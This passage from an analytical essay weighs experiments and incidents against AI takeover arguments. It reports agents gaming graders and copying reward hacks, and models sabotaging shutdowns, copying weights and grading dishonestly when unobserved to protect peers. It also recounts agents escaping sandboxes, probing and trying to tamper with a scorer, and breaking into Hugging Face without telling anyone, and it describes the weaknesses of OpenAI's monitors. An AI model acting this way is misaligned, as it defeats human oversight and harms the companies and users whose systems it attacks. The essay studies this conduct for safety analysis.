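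*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, on opinions, in which 19 models discussed 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Well-chosen instructions and further training for persuasion increased the models' influence more than tailoring the arguments to each person did. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate.

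The quiz takers risked little by changing an answer, and they had no colleague to consult and no reason to suspect a plot. A technician asked to replace a cable in a data centre has an employer and a procedure to follow. The trials show that a model can slightly influence a sizeable share of strangers, but they don't measure how many people would keep a secret for it, which was the main difficulty with informed helpers in the earlier calculations.

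### Programs that help other programs

AI agents can also recruit other agents. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes an experiment by the research company AE Studio, in which nine coding agents had to repair a faulty pricing service while guarding a secret token. The solution was on a forum run by 24 other agents, but to join, an agent had to hand over the token and run an unfamiliar setup script. In 181 trials with this forum, agents leaked the token in 15% and ran the script in 24%. With an ordinary forum, the rates were 2% and 0%.

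Agents told they were on their last attempt before replacement ran the script in 34% of cases, compared with 19% for agents under no such pressure. The earlier takeover formula predicts an increase, since an agent that expects replacement has less to lose. The result doesn't show that the agents weighed their future reward. A model trained on human writing might take more risks under threat because people in its training data do.

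The helpers were poor at keeping secrets. Only 8 of the 43 agents that gave up the token told their users without being asked, but all 43 admitted it when asked. Of the 117 script runs, agents disclosed 15 unprompted and admitted 109 when questioned. If ten such helpers decided independently whether to speak up, the chance that none would do so unprompted would be about 13% at the token rate, or 25% at the script rate. A single round of questions would almost certainly expose them. These rates are far above the 1% per helper in the earlier example, although a confession may come too late to undo the damage.

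The results also depended on the model. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, while cheaper models such as DeepSeek V4 Flash accounted for many of the leaks. An agent looking for helpers would presumably choose the cheaper models, so the behavior of the most compliant model available matters more than the average across models.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Cohen expects other advanced agents to side with a takeover. A simpler possibility is that agents copy one another's misconduct without making any deal. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the largest test of this. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting each model session that submitted work as one agent. Reward hacking here means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

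Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade agents to change the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test required. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the automatic check had accepted it.

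The main results for GPT-5.6-luna, the model in most of the experiments, come from several different set-ups:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone, with no teammates | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
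| At least one cheating neighbour in a network of 256 agents | 44% |
| No cheating neighbour in such a network | 2% |

The strongest causal evidence comes from records that Vaid planted, changing one feature at a time. When the record contained one accepted cheat, 96% of GPT-5.6-luna agents cheated, compared with 44% when it contained none. With GPT-4.1, the accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86%. GPT-5.6-terra reacted less strongly, cheating in 58% of cases with the accepted cheat and 17% without it. GPT-5.6-luna's high starting rate is probably due to a sentence in the instructions saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. Vaid found that among agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated with that sentence and 4 of 68 cheated without it.

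Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat both acts as permission and supplies a method. The effect of the labels supports the idea of permission. Some agents also copied a rejected cheat, which supports the idea of a method, because the record showed them the only kind of code that could pass the faulty test.

In the networks, each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, with no labels. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest work. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. The comparison between 44% and 2% is weaker evidence than the planted records, because chance and the agents' own behaviour determined who had a cheating neighbour, apart from the planted agents. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem, so the cheating did not persist in the network.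 It did carry over within a single conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

One line in a shared record moved almost every copy of a model in the same direction, although the agents didn't conspire and nobody offered them anything. In the example of the ten overseers, each overseer decided independently. Overseers that read one another's verdicts might fail together as these agents did, even if each would do its job when alone.

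Honest agents could also reduce cheating in the group. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat cut this to 12, and two cut it to 2. The same warning was much less effective if the record already marked the cheat as accepted: 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Cheating was about as common when the cheater endorsed it (53 of 84 agents) as when it didn't (54 of 84). So an agent that wanted to corrupt its overseers this way would gain little from arguing with them, and would need the system to accept a bad example before anyone objected.

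### Whether agents report or protect one another

Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. If the cases are independent, the true rate of failing to report could still be as high as about 3.5%, at 95% confidence. A conspiracy that needed the silence of even one such overseer would have little chance of success. But reporting a broken test is easier than accusing a colleague, and the model had nothing to gain from staying quiet. Vaid also cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so how the models rank may depend on the task.

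*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested whether models protect one another from being shut down. All eight models named in its abstract, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did so at least some of the time. They deliberately put errors in their answers, changed settings to disable a shutdown, or copied another model's weights, the numbers that make up its neural network. The rate reached 99% in some conditions. Models protected cooperative peers more often, but also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative.

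In one setup described in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a model was assigned to grade its peers. In some cases it graded accurately when it thought people were watching and altered the scores when it thought they were not. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune that the instructions never mentioned protecting a peer. The models learned about their past dealings with the peer from documents in the test environment.

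Cohen's overseers stay silent because the stronger agent promises them reward. These models received no offer, so their motive must be something else, perhaps patterns of loyalty learned from human writing. Such a motive would make Cohen's bargain easier to strike. Suppose an overseer in the earlier example treats exposing a peer as a loss of 0.1 per step, which lowers the value of reporting from 0.9 to 0.8. To stay silent, it then needs to trust each of the other nine at only about 0.977, compared with almost 0.99 before. This loyalty might not persist in real use, because the experiments gave models a history with their peer that could suggest a story about friendship. The 99% figure is also the highest rate across conditions and shouldn't be taken as typical.

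### Whether training produces agents that aim at reward

The four strategic premises matter only if the agent has a motive to intervene. Turner objected that reward shapes an agent during training without becoming its goal. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to test whether trained models seek reward. They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader (whatever scores its answers) rewards. In one case, a researcher asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number, while a stray block of data showed a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

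A model may distrust claims in its instructions, so Højmark and colleagues changed its beliefs through further training. They wrote synthetic news articles, textbooks and papers that treated an invented fact as true. One copy of the model learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. Another copy learned the reverse. If $f$ stands for comprehensions, $G$ for the grader and $D$ for the opposing authority, the measure is

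$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The first term is how often the first copy writes comprehensions, and the second is how often the other copy does. If the copies use them 70% and 30% of the time, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. If they follow the leadership, the gap is negative, and if they ignore both, it is zero. The authorities' opposite wishes matter because a model that only learned that comprehensions are popular might also use more of them, regardless of what any grader wants.

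Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of o3 saved at several stages of one training run, all without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run, while gaps between other authorities stayed small. They then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task, but this belief made little difference to the early version.

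The researchers checked the measure on models whose leanings they already knew. Training the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards raised its average gap from 33 to 86 points. The initial gap of 33 shows that the model was already somewhat sensitive to graders before this training. The researchers also trained three versions of the model to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and the method identified the right authority each time on a set of short Python tasks.

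The companion paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), proposes that reinforcement learning is the main cause, because following the grader earns high reward under almost any reward function. Recent theory describes how this could happen even if nobody rewards such reasoning. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from biology, where it describes how the average of a trait changes in a population under selection. In a simple version for a trained model, each training step makes a response more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. The average level of a trait $z$ then changes by

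$$\Delta \bar z = \eta \, \text{Cov}(r, z)$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\eta$ is the size of the step, and the covariance is positive if responses with the trait tend to earn more. Suppose half of a model's responses include reasoning about the grader and earn 0.6 on average, while the rest earn 0.4. With $\eta = 1$, the share that includes such reasoning rises from 50% to 55% in one step. If only 1% of responses include it, the share rises to about 1.2%, and if none do, it can't rise at all. In simulations of a small artificial policy, *Trait Hitchhiking* found the same pattern. A trait that played no part in the reward spread when it went along with high reward and declined when it went along with low reward.

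*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to compare reasoning about reward with habits that earn reward without any thought about it. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to win out over the habits. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. This suggests the hypothesis that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

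An invented example shows why. An agent trains for 1,000 steps, split evenly among its environments, and each step multiplies the weight of every strategy that earns reward in that environment by 1.01. Each environment has one habit that earns reward only there. Reward-seeking earns reward everywhere but starts with a thousandth of any habit's weight. With one environment, both strategies grow equally, so reward-seeking still has a thousandth of the habit's weight at the end. With two, each habit grows for only 500 steps, and reward-seeking ends up with about a seventh of a habit's weight. With ten, each habit grows for only 100 steps, and reward-seeking ends up with almost eight times a habit's weight.

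If this is right, training agents broadly enough to be useful also makes Turner's objection less likely to hold. The calculation assumes that reward-seeking works equally well everywhere and has no drawbacks, but reasoning about a grader takes time, and developers can penalise it when they see it.

An experiment at Anthropic suggests the trait may be limited to graded work. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026), Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model hacked its tests freely, but was no worse than the ordinary version on safety tests that involved no grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot and declined to escape onto the internet. When the researchers told the model it would be graded and made a grader visible, they could get it to do such things.

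This supports Cohen's claim that agents can come to follow the signal that scores them. But the models in these experiments only changed their answers to suit what they believed a grader wanted, which is far short of seizing control of the grader. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks it for some other purpose. The planning horizon is another gap in the evidence. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as an AI that wants high reward in the current episode. This agent resembles the myopic one in the earlier calculations, which had too few steps left for a takeover to be worthwhile. There is now good evidence that training can make a model care about its grader, but much less evidence that it makes a model care about reward years ahead.

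### From tested agents to stronger ones

The agents in these experiments had almost no chance of taking over anything, so their restraint is weak evidence of what a similar agent would do if its chance were 0.95. Their misconduct is more informative, because a motive that appears in a weak agent may persist in a stronger one.

Sample size sets another limit. All 3,055 agents in Vaid's second network problem followed the rule, but if the agents were independent, that result is consistent at 95% confidence with a true violation rate of up to about 0.1%. A company that ran a million such agents could still see almost a thousand violations. A good average can also hide a weakness that an opponent could exploit, as the ring attack on KataGo shows. The program had played an enormous number of games before anyone trained an attacker to look for one.

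Cohen's claim that tests are uninformative about a capable planner assumes that the agent can recognise them. The results on honesty give this some support, since the late version of o3 was honest or dishonest depending on what it thought the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues conclude that a reward-seeking model may score highly on safety tests, so a good score doesn't distinguish it from a model that developers can trust. Their method partly avoids this problem because it measures how a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs and doesn't rely on a single good or bad answer.

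That advantage may not last. In an online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a reader asked whether the method works partly because developers don't yet use it in training, so models have had no reason to distrust synthetic documents. A more capable agent might notice that two convenient facts about graders had appeared in its memory. Højmark and colleagues recommend looking for reward-seeking during training as well as after release. Comparing successive versions would at least show whether the trait was growing before an agent could hide it.

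## What incidents with working AI agents show

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of them were apparently trying to find out how the scorer in their test worked. This is a rare example, outside a planned experiment, of agents investigating something close to the source of their reward.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

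The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to capture a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI ran the agents in separate sandboxes, or closed computing environments, and meant to keep them apart. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated on an improvised message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

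About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model had the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible, though OpenAI had not intended this. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The takeover formula may explain why, since an agent that expects a score of 0 if it follows the rules, and also 0 if people catch it cheating, loses nothing by trying to cheat. Its threshold is therefore zero, and any chance of success justifies an attempt.

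### Whether the agents experimented on their reward

The score in ExploitGym is analogous to reward, although the test doesn't train the model. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would inspect their transcripts and reject any flag they had not captured in the intended way. To make the scorer record a pass for work they had not done, some tried to substitute easier software for their targets, some tried to falsify their transcripts, and some looked for ways to tamper with the scorer. In all three approaches, the agents treated the score as depending on what reaches the scorer, as the proximal model does.

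The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not included the transcript check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. This gives mixed support to the premise that agents outplan people. The agents got into a real company's production systems in a few days, but they did it to get past a check that did not exist. Wijk and colleagues add that many had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful.

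The scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped, so no agent could learn from its own result. With the board, agents could get around this by leaving behind small programs, or "trip-wires", that would send information to the others when the scorer ran. One trip-wire eventually revealed part of the command that started the scorer.

The trip-wires were experiments on the provision of reward, and the agent that first proposed them made a calculation much like the experiment inequality. Shortly before submitting, it considered a more ambitious version. It estimated that this would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might have a more than 20% chance of ruining its own task, so it deleted the trip-wire. The risk it considered was a malfunction, and its quoted reasoning doesn't mention the possibility that people would notice.

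Other agents ran experiments that could only hurt themselves. Recruiters on the board looked for agents with little working time left and urged them to risk or end their runs for the good of the group. They pressed hardest on agents that had already seen their flag and so expected the scorer to reject them. One agent agreed even though it had a large budget left, after reasoning that its own utility was "maybe already near zero".

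To see how this changes the inequality, suppose an agent has a 0.1 chance of passing and gives it up for a test that raises the chances of 300 other agents by 0.001 each. The group gains 0.3 expected passes and loses 0.1, but the agent itself gains nothing. An agent that maximises its own reward would refuse unless its chance of passing were already zero. The sacrifices suggest that these agents were not pure reward-maximisers, even though they spent days studying a scorer. Such sacrifices also allow a group to carry out experiments that none of its members would find worthwhile alone.

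On 19 July, agents went beyond gathering information. Five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195* (November 2026). OpenAI's technical report also describes agents from a second unreleased model that regained administrator access that day using material earlier agents had left behind. Changing an evaluation's settings affects the process that produces the score, so it is closer to reward intervention than anything the trip-wires did. Wijk and colleagues did not examine these events because OpenAI had limited their investigation to the period up to 13 July.

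### How agents recruited other agents

When the attack began, 533 agents were already active on the board, and more than 90% of them joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping their peers, with many agents in more than one group. It classified learning about the scorer as the main motive for about 60. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

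One agent did much of the organising. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it.

Cohen's strong agent recruits helpers by promising them maximal reward, but explicit trades were very rare on this board, and agents mostly gave away what they found. OpenAI thinks this sharing came from training. It had taught its models to cooperate through an official tool, and some then learned to cooperate through improvised channels, which training reinforced. Helpers therefore needed much less inducement than in Cohen's account, at least among copies of a model that had similar tasks and faced the same obstacle.

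The agents' cooperation was sometimes incompetent. One agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and then went ahead. After another accidentally posted under a peer's name, at least 19 agents adopted cryptographic signatures to prove who they were. At least one reader then acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### What people contributed

People also helped the agents, mostly without being recruited. Hugging Face users had left working credentials in public view. Agents requested access to restricted datasets and got approval for a few. Whoever approved the requests presumably thought they were routine. These people fit the earlier description of unwitting helpers.

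An older case distinguishes more clearly between what a system sought and what a person chose. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes a test in which the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. The model sought help and lied to get it, while the worker chose to do a small paid job for what seemed to be a person.

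In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5. Users protested, and the company restored the older model for paying subscribers within days. The users were defending a system they liked or relied on, and their campaign didn't require the model to seek anything. Such loyalty still weakens the threat of shutdown, and an agent that wanted to stay in use could benefit from it without recruiting anybody.

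### Objections, but no reports

No agent alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered it. Some of these thought that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. A few took their concerns to the message board, treating it as the proper authority.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access. A peer objected to deceiving a person directly and vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating someone to get into a system), and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. A reader noted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* that the vetoing agent had itself found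 the Hugging Face credentials and opened the attack.

If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of reporting, all of them would have stayed silent in only about one in 170,000 such incidents. With a 0.1% chance each, all would have stayed silent in 30% of them. The 1% used earlier for informed human helpers is clearly too high for these agents. But none of them was assigned to oversee the others, and OpenAI had given them no obvious person to tell, so their silence is weak evidence of what an agent would do if its task were to watch others and it had a working alarm.

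The AI that the investigators used was closer to an overseer. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for the investigators to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had. An overseer that adopts its subject's point of view might fail to report a plot even without a bargain like the one Cohen describes.

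### When people noticed

Staff at OpenAI saw signs of trouble long before the attack. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What people saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and forbidden internet access | Agents went on using message boards |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
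| 5 July | An outage led staff to discover that agents had gained administrator access to a shared service | Staff rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert pointed to activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the test and connected its agents to the break-in |

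OpenAI made the connection nine days after its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and almost eight weeks after the first sighting in May. It had asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Axios (2026) reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI missed some signals and failed to act on others.

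These dates bear on $q$, the chance of detection in the experiment inequality. OpenAI's tools and staff repeatedly detected signs of the agents' activity, and on 27 June they linked it to the right test and saw the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still had not grasped the board's importance in early July. Better sensors alone would not have fixed this, because the failure was mostly in recognising the danger and acting on it.

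The agents also made little effort to avoid human attention. They often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of wanting to deceive people. The agents didn't seem interested in falsifying their written reasoning either, although it recorded what they were doing. So people were slow to respond to agents that were barely hiding from them. An agent waiting for a good moment, as in Cohen's account, would be harder to catch.

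### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the main model in July. In August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), it paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in training and evaluating its most capable models. That pause followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access, which the summer's measures had not prevented.

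The pauses removed opportunities only while they lasted. The lasting measures, from that document and the August technical report, bear on different premises:

| Measure | Premise it attacks | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| No live internet access during frontier training | The agent can recruit helpers | The isolation has no gaps |
| AI monitors that read agents' reasoning and alert staff | Experiments go unnoticed | Agents write down what they intend |
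| A central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order | The agent outplans people | Somebody gives the order |
| OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment | No rival holds the agent in check | Those models report what they find |

Of the four, removing internet access responds most directly to what happened in July, since it cuts agents off from outside computers, credentials and people. It doesn't by itself stop agents inside the same system from recruiting one another. To address that, OpenAI plans more training on how to treat messages from unverified sources.

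The 35-second halt limits what an agent can do once people have decided to act. At the average rate in July, agents would have posted about six messages in that time. But people took 23 days after the alert of 27 June to decide to shut down the test, so the rules for responding to alerts matter more than the speed of the halt. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something serious, and it expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. It calculates in hindsight that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though this estimate is for agents that reasoned openly.

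OpenAI also worked on the models' motive to attack, which none of the four premises covers. It found that in ExploitGym, ChatGPT's instructions and software could make models more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Even if this had cut the number of attackers from 700 to seven, those seven might still have made some of the breakthroughs, because several were the work of single agents.

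OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model, and even the company's own researchers could no longer use it. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader worried that future models would learn from this to avoid getting caught. A harsher penalty may deter an attempt, but it also gives an agent that has already misbehaved more reason to hide the evidence.

### What the record leaves out

None of these cases involved takeover. The agents at Hugging Face gained extensive access, but the company shut them out on 13 July. One of them noticed that its connection had stopped working, guessed that the service was overloaded, and decided to wait. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The incident is good evidence that agents will go to great lengths to influence a score, but there is no sign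 that they wanted to keep control after their tasks ended, as Cohen's argument assumes a long-term planner would.

The record also includes only incidents that somebody noticed. The agents in this case caused an outage and set off several alarms. If people notice 90% of noisy incidents and 5% of quiet ones, and the two are equally common, the record will hold 18 noisy incidents for every quiet one, making misbehaving agents look easy to spot. Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get.

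Incidents can stay out of public view even after they are noticed. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reports about 18,000 posts on an old German-language wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were sharing answers to a timed research task, and the case was apparently separate from the July attack. Their activity collapsed a day after OpenAI employees found out, but outside researchers had to reconstruct what happened from the wiki's edit history, without access to the agents' reasoning.

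OpenAI chose which dates and questions the outside investigators could cover in the July attack, and it could remove non-public information from what they published. The investigators took no payment and say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. Several readers on LessWrong still thought the terms were too restrictive for an independent inquiry. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has counted dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones.
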